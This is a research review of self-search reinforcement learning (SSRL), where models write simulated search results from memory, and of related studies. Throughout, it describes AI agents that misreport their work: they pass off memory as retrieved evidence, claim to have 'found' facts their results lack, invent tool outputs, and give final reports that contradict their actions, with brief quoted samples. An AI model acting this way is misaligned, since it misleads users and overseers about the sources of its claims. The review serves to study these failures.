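Fan and colleagues claim in their abstract that SSRL shows the potential of internal knowledge to reduce hallucination. They go further in their introduction, saying that the trained models provide world knowledge, "thus reducing hallucination". But they don't measure hallucination separately from the accuracy of final answers.

Models trained with SSRL were much more accurate than untrained ones, so they gave fewer wrong final answers on those question sets, unless the untrained models often declined to answer. If hallucination means a wrong final answer, this is some evidence for the claim. It isn't evidence that the search results became more truthful, since exact match would give all five trained transcripts a perfect score, even those with the wrong plant family and the wrong birth dates.

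Accuracy also doesn't distinguish a model that admits ignorance from one that makes something up. Wei, Yang and colleagues argue in *TruthRL* that a truthful model must not only be accurate but also recognise when it is unsure and decline to answer. SSRL doesn't reward this, so a model could become more accurate by recalling more facts while still inventing answers to the remaining questions.

Fan and colleagues also tested four SSRL-trained models on 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. Without real search, the models answered between 2.7 and 7.0 per cent correctly. (The lowest figure can't be exact, since 2.7 per cent of 200 questions is 5.4 correct answers.) The researchers acknowledge that internal knowledge alone doesn't help on this test. They don't report how often the models declined to answer, but if the models usually guessed, as the reward encourages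 them to, most of these rollouts ended in a false answer.

An earlier passage in the paper also fits poorly with the claim. After finding that majority voting brought untrained models little benefit, Fan and colleagues say that the knowledge the models present is vague and that precision remains a challenge. Training may have improved precision, but final-answer scores can't measure by how much.

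Existing tests for search agents don't transfer easily to self-search. *CAFE* (2026), a paper on agents that improve through feedback on their searches, counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains any factual claim that the retrieved evidence doesn't support. Self-search retrieves no evidence, so under a strict reading every factual answer would count as hallucinated. If the self-written block counted as evidence, a false birth date would pass because the model had written it there. A useful test would have to compare each claim in the block with an outside reference, whether or not the final answer was correct.

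### Can a model name the true source of a memory?

A source name written from memory may still be meaningful. Some research suggests that naming a source can help a model recall text from it, and other researchers have tried to train models to identify the documents they learned from. None of these studies used SSRL-trained models, so they show what might be possible rather than what self-search does.

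*According to* (2023) tested the effect of adding instructions to ChatGPT's prompts, such as to use only information attributable to Wikipedia. It scored the answers with QUIP-Score, which measures how much of an answer's wording also appears in a chosen body of text. Compared with an ordinary prompt, prompts that asked for grounding in a source scored about the same or higher, and prompts that discouraged it scored the same or lower. Accuracy often stayed the same or improved, by up to 6 per cent on Natural Questions and 2.5 per cent on HotpotQA, the two question sets that supplied SSRL's training questions.

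The phrase "According to Wikipedia" might help a self-searching model recall facts. If so, training could favour the phrase indirectly, because it leads to more correct answers. This explanation would be less troubling than simple imitation of search results, but users would still see answers credited to a source the model never consulted.

QUIP-Score is also a limited test of where a model's knowledge came from. The researchers chose Wikipedia and told the model to draw on it, so the model didn't have to identify a source. Much of Wikipedia's text also appears elsewhere on the web, so the model could have learned a sentence from one of those copies. The score shows that the wording exists in Wikipedia, which is a form of support, but not that the model learned it there.

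*Verifiable by Design* (2024) uses the same score as a training signal, and SSRL has no comparable signal. For each prompt, the method samples several answers and ranks them by how much they quote from a chosen corpus. It then pairs answers of similar length where one quotes clearly more than the other, and trains the model to prefer the one that quotes more. Matching the lengths keeps the model from learning to prefer long or short answers instead.

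Naming a particular document is harder than quoting from a large collection. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) gives every document in the pretraining data a unique identifier. The model first learns from the documents and their identifiers, then practises answering questions and identifying the source. The practice questions cover only some of the documents, partly because writing questions for all of them would cost too much. The researchers then test the model on the rest. To identify those sources correctly, it has to link a fact to an identifier it saw only during pretraining.

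Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, apply a similar idea to Wikipedia, general web pages, scientific preprints and documents the model hasn't seen before. They observe that a model can answer correctly and still invent its citation. Their simpler method, Passive Indexing, puts an identifier at the end of each document during further pretraining. Active Indexing adds synthetic text that restates the document's facts in varied forms and combinations, which gives the model more than one way to connect a fact with its source. They test citations for single facts and for longer answers that contain several facts.

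Unlike SSRL, both methods supply training examples that tie facts to known documents. An ordinary model has seen many pages that mention Wikipedia or IMDb, so it may associate a film's cast with those sites and often be right. But in the Alice transcript, the model attached both names to the same sentence and swapped them freely, which looks more like a habit of phrasing than recall of two separate pages.

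A model can give a correct identifier for a document it didn't consult while answering. Huang and colleagues report that combining citations from memory with citations to retrieved documents makes a system more robust to poor search results. Users could interpret these citations correctly only if the system labeled the ones that came from memory.

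## What happens when real search replaces remembered results?

Fan and colleagues connected four SSRL-trained models to real search, and three of them then answered more questions correctly than they had from memory. The fourth, the 8-billion-parameter Llama, got worse. Most of the evidence is accuracy scores, which can show whether a model benefited from real results but not whether it kept track of which facts came from them. Three published transcripts with real results give more detail, and in one of them the model claims to have found a footballer whom its search results never identify.

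### Accuracy from memory alone

The table below gives average exact-match scores over six question sets for instruction-tuned models. The SSRL models answered from memory, while the others could use Google during the test.

| Model | SSRL, from memory (%) | Search-R1, with Google (%) | ZeroSearch, with Google (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.2 | 28.2 | 28.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1 | 37.1 | 41.5 |
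| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.2 | 35.9 | 37.5 |

Only the two Llama models in the table outperform models that rely on external search, although Fan and colleagues write that their models "consistently outperform" them. They suggest that Qwen models know less about the world. Even the Llama models scored lower with SSRL than with Search-R1 when training started from the base versions, which have had no instruction tuning (30.5 against 32.6 per cent for the smaller model and 34.4 against 40.4 for the larger).

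The larger Llama's narrow lead over ZeroSearch depends on one set of multi-step questions, Bamboogle, where SSRL scored 54.4 per cent and ZeroSearch 40.3. Without Bamboogle, ZeroSearch would lead 41.8 to 40.9. The two methods may also have been tested on different Bamboogle questions, because every score printed for Search-R1 and ZeroSearch matches a whole number of correct answers out of 72, whereas the scores of the instruction-tuned SSRL models match whole numbers out of 125. The smaller Llama's lead over its instruction-tuned rivals doesn't depend on Bamboogle.

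It is still impressive that a model without search can compete at all. The questions make this easier, because all six sets draw at least partly on Wikipedia, which is typically part of a language model's pretraining data.

### Many attempts and a single answer

Fan and colleagues first made the case for self-search with a more generous measure, called pass@k. It is the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it, they sampled K attempts at each question, counted the C correct ones, and calculated

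1 − (ways to choose k of the K − C wrong attempts) / (ways to choose k of all K attempts)

They then averaged the result over all questions. For example, if one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain only wrong answers, so pass@2 for that question is 0.5.

The untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama's score rose from 25.5 per cent with one attempt to 67.8 per cent with 1,024. With enough attempts, it also passed the 10 per cent that Fan and colleagues quote for OpenAI's much stronger o1 model on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions, though o1 had only one attempt per question.

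With so many attempts, luck can do much of the work. Suppose each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of hitting the right answer. The chance of at least one hit in 1,024 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 64 per cent. On a yes-or-no question, ten coin flips contain the right answer 99.9 per cent of the time. The researchers also fitted a curve to their results:

pass@k ≈ exp(a × k^b)

For the larger Llama, a is −1.263 and b is −0.183. Because b is negative, the curve approaches 100 per cent as k grows. If that held, the model would eventually answer every question, as unlimited guessing would. At 1,024 attempts, the curve gives 70.2 per cent, slightly above the actual score.

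A high pass@k is also of little use to someone who doesn't know the answer, because they can't tell which attempt to believe. Majority voting chooses the most common answer, but this works only if that answer is right. Suppose the model gives the right answer in 20 per cent of attempts, one particular wrong answer in 30 per cent, and scattered wrong answers in the rest. Ten attempts will include the right answer about 89 per cent of the time, yet a vote over many attempts will almost always choose that particular wrong answer. This would explain why extra votes added so little in Fan and colleagues' tests.

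SSRL aims to get a model to give the right answer on its first attempt instead of only occasionally. After training, the larger Llama's single answer was correct about as often as the untrained model had found the right answer in eight attempts (43.1 and 42.9 per cent), although the prompts and sampling settings differed. Other researchers have pursued similar gains without imitation search results. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) trains a 20-billion-parameter model by rewarding correct answers to trivia questions. Its earlier tests on existing models found that asking them to think step by step raised recall by 0.8 per cent on average, while forcing them to skip their reasoning lowered it by 6.9 per cent. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) examines whether reinforcement learning can improve recall without reasoning. This work is relevant to SSRL's gains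 from memory, but not to how a model treats retrieved text.

### Real text in the same block

Software replaces the model's own text in the information block with search results from Google or a local text collection. Fan and colleagues set a limit, K, on how many blocks it can replace. With K = 1, only the first block contains real search results, and the model presumably writes any later ones itself.

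Software first removes unfamiliar patterns from the search results. The paper doesn't list these patterns, but two transcripts from SSRL-trained models show what remains. Each block of results contains one to three short extracts, with no page titles, web addresses or publication dates. In a transcript about the founding of Citibank, one extract breaks off partway through a sentence about James Madison, after the words "served as the fourth". Broken sentences like this are among the few signs that the text came from a search engine.

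Titles and addresses would have shown both the model and a reader where the text came from. Without them, the self-written results can look better sourced than the real ones. In the Alice transcript, the model credits its invented results to Wikipedia and IMDb, while none of the published real extracts includes a website's name. If a model were asked to cite one of these extracts, it would have no address to copy. When K is small, a single rollout can also contain both real and self-written blocks in identical tags.

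Labeling the source of the text would restore part of what the cleaning removes. In the prompt used by *SOAR* (2026), a method for training search agents, the information block separates "internal" from "external" text, and the model then marks in another tag which kind it used. The software that performs SSRL's swap could easily add such a label to the blocks it fills, but the model would not have been trained to use it.

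The Citibank transcript shows why it can be hard to tell what a model took from a real result. The question is who was president of the United States when Citibank was founded. The first result gives the year as 1812. The model then searches for the president in 1812 and receives the broken extract, which names Madison but doesn't say when he held office. Its next thought still states that Madison was president in 1812. The model may have remembered this, or inferred it because the extract came back for that query. It searches again, and the new results supply the missing dates from outside the model, giving his term as 1809 to 1817.

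### Scores with real search

The next table shows how the average exact-match score changed as software replaced more of the self-written blocks.

| SSRL-trained model | Memory only (%) | Up to one real search (%) | Up to three (%) | All searches real (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1 | 41.6 | 35.5 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0 | 29.8 | 32.8 | 33.0 |
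| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.2 | 38.0 | 47.9 | 46.8 |

The larger Qwen model gained the most and finished about ten points above the Search-R1 and ZeroSearch versions of the same model. Some of that lead may come from the test conditions, since the ZeroSearch setup allowed at most two turns.

The gains were even larger on the 200 questions from SimpleQA, which the models could rarely answer from memory. The smaller Llama's score rose from 4.5 to 45.5 per cent and the larger's from 7.0 to 35.0. The two Qwen models rose from 2.7 and 4.0 per cent to 51.0 each. Most of the new correct answers must therefore have come from the search results. This is the best evidence that models trained only on search results they generated from memory can still use real text, though it doesn't show how they behave when the results lack the answer.

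The position of the real text also matters. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues took completed rollouts, replaced either the first or the last information block with real results, and had the model generate a new final answer. Replacing the first block helped every model except the larger Llama, while replacing the last block helped none and lowered the larger Qwen model's score from 30.2 to 28.2 per cent. The researchers conclude that the first search acts as an anchor for the rest of the rollout.

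The result for the last block has two possible explanations. The model may already have settled on an answer and given the new evidence too little weight. Or the last query may have been poor, since the models in the published transcripts often end by rechecking an answer they already have. If that answer concerns the wrong person, even an accurate search result about that person won't correct it.

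### Why did the larger Llama get worse?

With up to three real searches, the larger Llama fell from 48.0 to 33.2 per cent on Natural Questions, from 62.6 to 50.6 on TriviaQA, and from 54.4 to 36.6 on Bamboogle. It improved only on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 35.2 to 39.2.

Part of this fall may be chance variation in one test run. When all searches were real, the model averaged 2.6 searches per question, so most rollouts probably contained no more than three. For those rollouts, a limit of three is the same as no limit. Yet the model averaged 4.7 points higher without the limit, and scored 13.8 points higher on Bamboogle. For the other three models, the two averages differ by at most 1.1 points. Fan and colleagues give one score per condition with no error bars, so readers can't tell how much the results vary between runs. The smaller falls of 1.5 points with one real search and 2.9 with all searches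 real still need an explanation.

Fan and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the text the model learned to write for itself and the text a search engine returns. Self-written results are short, complete and on topic, while real extracts may be broken or irrelevant. *VideoResearchAgent* (2026) describes a similar danger for agents that search for videos. When trained on simulated retrieval, they can learn shortcuts that fail on the live web, where relevant videos may be missing or ranked too low. The paper's remedy is to vary the quality of the retrieved results during training. Its simulator retrieves real items from a collection, so the comparison with self-search is only an analogy.

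Even without a mismatch, poor retrieval could have hurt this model most, because it had the most correct answers in memory for bad search results to replace. But this doesn't explain its SimpleQA score. It had almost no correct answers in memory there, yet with real search it still finished 16 points behind both Qwen models, a gap that is unlikely to be chance even with only 200 questions. It either wrote worse queries or made worse use of the results.

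Before SSRL, the same model averaged 39.2 per cent when software supplied search results along with the question. After training, it averaged 35.5 per cent with up to three searches and 40.2 per cent when all searches were real. The model could evidently use retrieved text before SSRL, so a general inability to read it does not explain the lower score. However, the tests before and after training used different prompts and may have supplied different amounts of text.

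A third explanation is that the model relies too much on memory. During training, its own recollections may have helped it reach the answer, and real extracts now replace them. When an extract lacks the answer, the model loses that help. The model does not seem to have ignored the real results and answered as before, because its score should then have stayed near 43.1 per cent.

The SimpleQA scores suggest a problem with queries or with reading real text, more than a mere loss of good memories, but they don't show whether queries or reading is at fault. Researchers could test this by giving the larger Llama the search results that the larger Qwen model obtained for the same questions. If Llama's score rose to match Qwen's, Llama's own queries would be the likely cause. If its score stayed low, the model would probably be having trouble reading the results.

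### Choosing between memory and search

Fan and colleagues also tested a compromise in which the system uses real search only when the model seems unsure. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is high when many next words are plausible and low when one is much more likely than the rest. For possible next words with probabilities p, it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Two equally likely words give an entropy of 1 bit, while a 99 to 1 split gives about 0.08 bits. The first search is always real. After that, the system runs a real search if entropy rises as the model writes its query, and otherwise the model writes the results itself.

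| SSRL-trained model | All searches real: score (%) and average searches | Entropy rule: score (%) and average searches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.8, with 1.9 | 41.2, with 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.2, with 2.6 | 41.7, with 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0, with 3.0 | 33.9, with 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.8, with 2.6 | 43.4, with 1.9 |

The average number of searches fell by 20 to 42 per cent. That count includes self-searches, so the reduction in real searches may be larger. The larger Llama scored higher under this rule than with real search throughout, but lower than from memory alone. On SimpleQA, where memory is almost useless, the rule lowered all four scores by 2.5 to 6 points.

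Low entropy shows that a model is sure how to word its query, but its memory may still be wrong. The model that twice gave the same false birth date for Aryeh Ben-Eliezer might well have written its second query with low entropy, and the rule would then have let it confirm the date from memory. *AdaSearch* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a model to balance memory and search, with one prompt that allows searching and another that has the model answer from parametric memory. Using separate prompts also makes it clearer where an answer came from, because an answer given under the memory prompt can't have come from a search.

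### After training by majority vote

The models trained on their own majority answers made poorer use of real search. On the six question sets, the smaller Llama fell from 56.1 to 54.5 per cent when it received real results, and the smaller Qwen fell from 43.5 to 42.9. On BrowseComp, Llama fell from 6.2 to 4.1 and Qwen from 3.9 to 1.4. After ordinary SSRL, by contrast, the same Llama gained more than six points from real search on the six sets.

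Fan and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes models rely too heavily on internal knowledge. The models searched only once for almost every question, even on BrowseComp.

These models had trained on the benchmark questions, for up to 80 passes through the data. A model that has practised a question many times may have learned a fixed answer, which leaves little for a search engine to add. The fall could therefore reflect rehearsed answers to these particular questions rather than a general habit of trusting memory. Researchers would have to test the same models on questions they had never seen to distinguish the two explanations.

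### The footballer nobody found

One published BrowseComp question describes a footballer who moved clubs in the 2010s in exchange for another player. Its clues include that he had a coaching job abroad in 2020 and that the other player's last club was in a town with a castle. The question asks how many league goals the first player had scored for the club he left, and the reference answer is 76. Fan and colleagues show how the smaller Llama, after majority-vote training, answered it both with and without real search.

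In both versions, the model's query is essentially "Professional football player transferred in 2010s", which describes thousands of people. The vague query doesn't matter in self-search, because the model can still see the whole question. In the block it writes for itself, the model names Daniel Sturridge and says that he moved from Manchester City to Liverpool in 2013, became a coach at Middlesbrough in 2020, ended his career there, and scored 76 league goals for Manchester City.

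Most of this career is invented. Sturridge joined Liverpool from Chelsea, for a fee, and scored only five league goals for Manchester City. The story also doesn't fit the question, which places the coaching job in a different country and links the castle town to the other player. The block combines clues from the question with a famous name. Yet the final answer, 76, is correct. Since BrowseComp was part of the training set, the model may have learned to give this answer because it received the most votes among the model's earlier attempts.

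With real search, the same vague query returns a passage about Cristiano Ronaldo's move to Real Madrid and another about transfers in American college football. Neither fits the clues. The model's next thought still begins "Since I found the player", almost exactly as it did after the invented result, though it names no player. The thought includes a plan to look up his clubs and goals, but the model runs no further search and answers 105, a number that appears nowhere in the retrieved text.

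Here the model fabricates evidence, because it reasons as if the results had identified someone. The repeated phrase suggests that it had learned what to write after an information block, whatever the block contained. Self-search could encourage this habit because it gives a model little practice with failed searches. Li and colleagues include recovery from such failures among the skills that research agents can learn through reinforcement learning with real tools.

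This is only one example, and agents trained with real search can also produce claims that aren't in their results. The model was also trained by majority vote rather than by ordinary SSRL. In the two transcripts of ordinary SSRL with real search, the retrieved text supports the final answers.

### Replications and related experiments

No independent replication of the SSRL results appears to have been published. The preprint by Fan and colleagues has a single listed version, dated 14 August 2025. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) includes the method in a comparison table but doesn't retest it. *More-Efficient Agentic Search*, a summary on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, doesn't retest it either. It reports that three of the four models improved with Google, but doesn't discuss why the fourth didn't.

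Later experiments show that agents can learn to search without the live web. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) trains one agent with a local Wikipedia collection and another with Google, each for one pass through the same data. The agent trained with Google was 1.88 per cent more accurate on average over five tests, but its training took about 13 times as long. *SearchGym* (2026) trains agents in a purpose-built offline search environment and reports a relative improvement of 10.4 per cent over Search-R1 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In both cases, the training environment could supply facts that the agent lacked, so neither experiment tests self-search.

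*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) illustrates how simulated results can shape an agent's habits. Its simulator was designed to leave details out of the search extracts, so the agent had to open full pages to find them. During training, the average number of pages it opened per rollout rose from 2.5 to 4.0. For an agent trained on live search, where extracts often contained enough information, the average fell from 2.5 to 1.5. The agent trained on simulated search also scored higher on WideSearch, a test of broad information gathering, with 50.3 per cent against 45.6 per cent on a measure that combines accuracy and completeness. Self-written results have no full pages behind them, so by the same logic SSRL would give a model no reason to look beyond a short extract, though no one appears to have tested this.

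In *RING* (2026), the later method closest to self-search, a model also writes a retrieval block from memory before it answers. The model is first trained on a collection of documents. During reinforcement learning, a program compares the block's title and content with those documents and rewards a close match. A model trained this way would lose reward for inventing a title or altering a passage, even if its final answer were correct.

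## Do agents trained with real search also pass off memory as evidence?

Agents trained with real search also pass off memory as evidence, at least in small research models. *SOAR* reports that an agent trained with Search-R1, which supplies real search results throughout training, fabricated evidence in about one in six rollouts. Experiments with other tools, and Anthropic's reports on its Claude models, show related errors in much larger systems. None of this research tests SSRL, so it can't show how much self-search adds to the problem. It does provide a baseline for how often such errors occur without self-search, which is needed before blaming self-search for them.

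### Facts that the search results lacked

In one transcript from *SOAR*, a Search-R1 agent is asked where France and the United States signed the Louisiana Purchase in 1803. Its search returns three documents that cover the price, the date of the treaty and the later ceremonies, but none mentions Paris. The agent's next thought begins "From the search results, I know", and it then names Paris. This answer is correct, so an outcome reward would give it full credit.

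In another transcript, the agent has to decide which of two films came out first. The search results give 1992 as the release date of *Ek Ladka Ek Ladki* but contain nothing about *The Original Latin Kings of Comedy*. The agent writes that it "found" a release date of 1978 for the second film, which actually came out in 2002, and so gives the wrong answer. A second agent, trained with SOAR's own method, also produced 1978 when it listed what it remembered, so the date looks more like a shared false memory than a random guess.

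Both transcripts resemble the one about the footballer, in which a model trained by majority vote wrote "Since I found the player" after results that identified nobody. The Search-R1 agent trained with real search results throughout and still claimed to have found something that its results didn't contain.

### What the judge counted

*SOAR* compares its own method with retrained versions of Search-R1 and two later methods, AutoRefine and IKEA. AutoRefine has an agent refine the retrieved text as it reasons, and IKEA teaches an agent to balance its own knowledge against search. All the agents started from Qwen2.5 base models and trained on about 170,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. For each query, a retriever returned three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

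The test covered 51,713 questions from seven sets, and a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged the rollouts. It found evidence fabrication in 16.0 per cent of cases for Search-R1, 13.4 per cent for IKEA (13.2 per cent in a table in the same paper) and 11.1 per cent for AutoRefine. These rates appear to be for the 3-billion-parameter agents.

Under its instructions, the judge checks whether the "reasoning steps or the final answer actually depend on facts" in the information block, regardless of whether the answer is correct. It doesn't check whether the agent claimed to have read those facts. An agent that wrote "I remember that it was Paris" would presumably fail, as would one that credited Paris to its search results, so some of the 16 per cent may be open use of memory. This could matter most for IKEA, which encourages agents to use memory when it is good enough. The instructions also don't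 cover rollouts without a search.

The count could also be too low. The instruction doesn't require every step to depend on the search results, so a judge could pass a rollout like the one about the films, where only one of the two dates came from a document.

The researchers reviewed 200 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 197. But if the sample was random, most of those decisions probably concerned rollouts without fabrication. At Search-R1's rate, only about 32 of 200 rollouts would include fabrication, and three mistakes could be a noticeable share of those. The reviewers also used the judge's own criteria, so their agreement doesn't show whether the criteria capture false claims about sources.

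Search-R1 fabricated evidence in 7.57 per cent of rollouts with a correct answer and 24.14 per cent of those with a wrong one. Together with the overall rate, these figures imply that roughly 23 per cent of the fabricating rollouts still reached the correct answer. The higher rate among wrong answers doesn't prove that fabrication caused them, because a hard question can lead to both poor search results and a wrong answer.

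### Does the reward cause it?

*SOAR* attributes this to the outcome reward, which, like SSRL's, is the same whether the agent recalled the answer or read it on a page. It adds that when an answer is wrong, the low reward doesn't show whether the agent's memory failed or it misread the evidence. Training therefore reinforces recall whenever it produces a correct answer, but doesn't correct the specific error behind a wrong one.

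This is plausible, but the paper gives no fabrication rate for the base models before reinforcement learning, so readers can't tell whether the training raised the rate or left it unchanged.

One of the paper's experiments comes closer to testing what causes fabrication. For 5 per cent of the training questions, all of which the model could answer from memory, the researchers replaced the correct search results with misleading ones. On these questions, an agent that relied on its memory would do better than one that relied on the search results. With this change, fabrication on the test questions rose by 2.15 percentage points for Search-R1, 1.79 for IKEA and 1.51 for AutoRefine.

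All three changes are small but in the direction the researchers predicted. The paper's four evaluation runs appear to repeat only the test, not the training, so two separate training runs might differ by as much by chance. The model size is also unclear, because the accuracy scores printed for this experiment match those of the 7-billion-parameter agents, while Search-R1's starting fabrication rate matches that of the 3-billion-parameter agent.

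Results from a setup where 5 per cent of questions favour memory are a poor guide to SSRL, where every search result comes from memory, because the two reward different behaviour. In the altered questions, the information block contradicts what the model remembers, and the agent gets more reward by disregarding the block. In SSRL, the block contains what the model remembers, and relying on it is usually rewarded. An SSRL agent could plausibly end up trusting the block more than a Search-R1 agent does.

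### When a tool returns only part of the answer

An agent can also mislead its user by treating an incomplete result as complete. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested this in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* with Llama-3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. These are general-purpose models that companies have released, not small search agents built for one experiment. The 30 tasks involved files, databases, a command line and a local web server, but no search engine.

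In each of 2,100 runs, the researchers set one tool call to fail in one of nine ways. Retrying cleared a timeout, network error or locked database half the time, but never cleared a refused permission, missing login, missing item, failed command, garbled output or partial output. Claude Opus 5.5 compared the final answers with the known correct answers. It classed an answer as fabricated if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

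Overall, 17.3 per cent of runs ended in a fabricated answer. DeepSeek-V4 had the lowest rate, at 5.5 per cent, and the smaller Llama had the highest, at 25.9 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the correct answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9 against 67.6 per cent of runs) but fabricated more than three times as often, at 19.0 per cent. How well a model recovers from faults is evidently a poor guide to how it behaves when it can't recover.

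Partial output was the most dangerous fault, with fabricated answers in 38.3 per cent of runs. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up, and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars, when the correct total was 48,750. The 38.3 per cent figure may be an underestimate, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the partial-output runs.

Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying mistake silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data when it first sees it and builds its answer on it. When a fault returned partial or garbled data, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8 per cent of those 554 runs ended in a fabricated answer. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether more repeats help, and repeating couldn't have repaired the data because these faults returned the same damaged output every time. Across all the persistent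 faults, agents fabricated answers in 7.0 per cent of runs where they retried a visibly failing call three or more times, and in 20.7 per cent of runs where they did so once or not at all. But the second group includes runs with partial or garbled output, where the faulty call never visibly failed, so part of the gap probably reflects the type of fault. Repeated retries may also simply be a sign that the agent had noticed something was wrong.

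A more controlled experiment kept the task and the point of failure the same and varied only what the tool returned.

| What the tool returned | Correct (%) | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading partial data | 42.0 | 35.2 | 22.8 |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6 | 19.8 | 24.7 |
| A statement that the data was unavailable | 60.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

The agent in the sales example added up the rows it had received and wrongly assumed that there were no others, so it wasn't passing off memory as evidence. The cases in the last two rows of the table are closer to the problem in self-search, because the tool returned no data and some agents still stated a false result. Even then, a wrong value could have come from another file rather than from the model's memory.

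Search results are nearly always partial. A retriever returns a few passages, which may cover the right subject but lack the needed fact, as the documents about the Louisiana Purchase did. SSRL gives an agent little practice with such results. The released models in these tests presumably had plenty of practice with real tools, yet incomplete data still often misled most of them.

An instruction to report missing data and never invent values lowered the overall fabrication rate from 17.3 to 13.7 per cent, but didn't lower it for partial output (38 per cent before and 40 after). The instruction can't help when the agent hasn't detected a gap. Kaynar and colleagues cut fabrication more, to 10.8 per cent, by combining a second model that supervised the agent with a program that checked whether the values in an answer appeared in the tool outputs. This helped least with partial output, where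 the rate fell only to 32.1 per cent, because a total calculated from half the rows is consistent with everything the agent saw.

### Training that leads models to invent tools

Models sometimes invent a result when they have no tool. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on requests that each needed one of 296 tools, and withheld that tool. In one version the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

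In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was asked to look up a restaurant's address with a named tool that wasn't available. The model claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". This was the released model, before the researchers trained it further.

They then trained it with reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks in which software ran the model's tool calls and returned the results. One version had to write out its reasoning before acting, while another called tools directly. The training data, reward and settings were otherwise the same.

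| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucination with no tools (%) | Hallucination with an irrelevant tool (%) | Score on the training task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning, more than reinforcement learning in general, accounts for the increase. The comparison only partly supports this. The version that reasoned also learned the task much better, so it may have invented tools more often because it had a stronger habit of using them. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to compare both versions when they performed the task equally well.

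A second control makes it less likely that training damaged the model in general. The model that reasoned lost only 2.6 and 1.4 points on two tests of instruction-following, and its score on a test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5 per cent. Hallucination also rose after training on mathematics problems that involved no tools, so practice with tools can't be the only cause.

Among larger models, the reasoning versions also did worse, though by less. With no tools available, the rate was 10.8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 17.6 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. For Kimi K2, it was 1.0 per cent for the ordinary version and 4.4 per cent for the reasoning version. The models in each pair differ in more than reasoning, because the developer gave the second one extra training. Qwen3 allows a cleaner test, since users can switch its reasoning on and off. Turning it on raised the 8-billion-parameter model's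 rate from 36.2 to 56.8 per cent with an irrelevant tool, but only from 4.1 to 5.4 per cent with no tools, a difference of about four responses.

The scoring is strict enough to inflate these rates. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, was instructed to count any direct answer as a hallucination, even if the model never claimed to have used a tool. It also had to count any call to the missing tool, whether or not the model then invented a result. In the version with an irrelevant tool, the system prompt told the model that it needed to call functions, which would tend to discourage it from declining. Yin and colleagues checked some of the judge's decisions by hand and say that the vast majority were right, but give no numbers.

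Kaynar and colleagues found what looks like the opposite effect. When they stopped their agents from reasoning step by step, the rate of fabricated answers rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent. Both findings can be true. In their tests, a tool usually returned a result, and reasoning gave the agent a chance to notice that the result was incomplete. A model with no tools has no result to inspect, so a longer chain of reasoning may only give it more opportunity to make one up.

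The table suggests that an increase in the rate after self-search training would not be enough to show that self-search caused it, because the rate rose from 34.8 to 90.2 per cent in training where software, not the model, supplied the tool results.

### Rates for deployed Claude models

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on testing and safety, with each major Claude model. One of its tests is for what the company calls input hallucination. According to the news article *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), this includes inventing the contents of files and pretending to have a tool that the model lacks.

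*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for prompts that call for a capability the model doesn't have. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided hallucination on 26.0 per cent of them and Mythos Preview on 84.8 per cent. These percentages come from a chart, so they need some caution, but they are consistent with the summary's description of earlier models, which frequently wrote out both a tool call and its result, as if a command line or database had really run.

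That is very close to self-search, except that nobody asked the model to supply the reply. Anthropic discloses only the outline of how it trains Claude, so outsiders can't rule out that something similar to self-search contributed. But in Fan and colleagues' transcripts, models without self-search training also wrote convincing search results when prompted to, which suggests that models can learn to imitate search results from more ordinary training.

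Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, uses a different measure, the share of reinforcement-learning episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. A classifier flagged 0.18 per cent of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59 per cent for Opus 4.6 in the same training environments. Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. The card also states that the new model is less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs or to claim falsely that it has finished a task.

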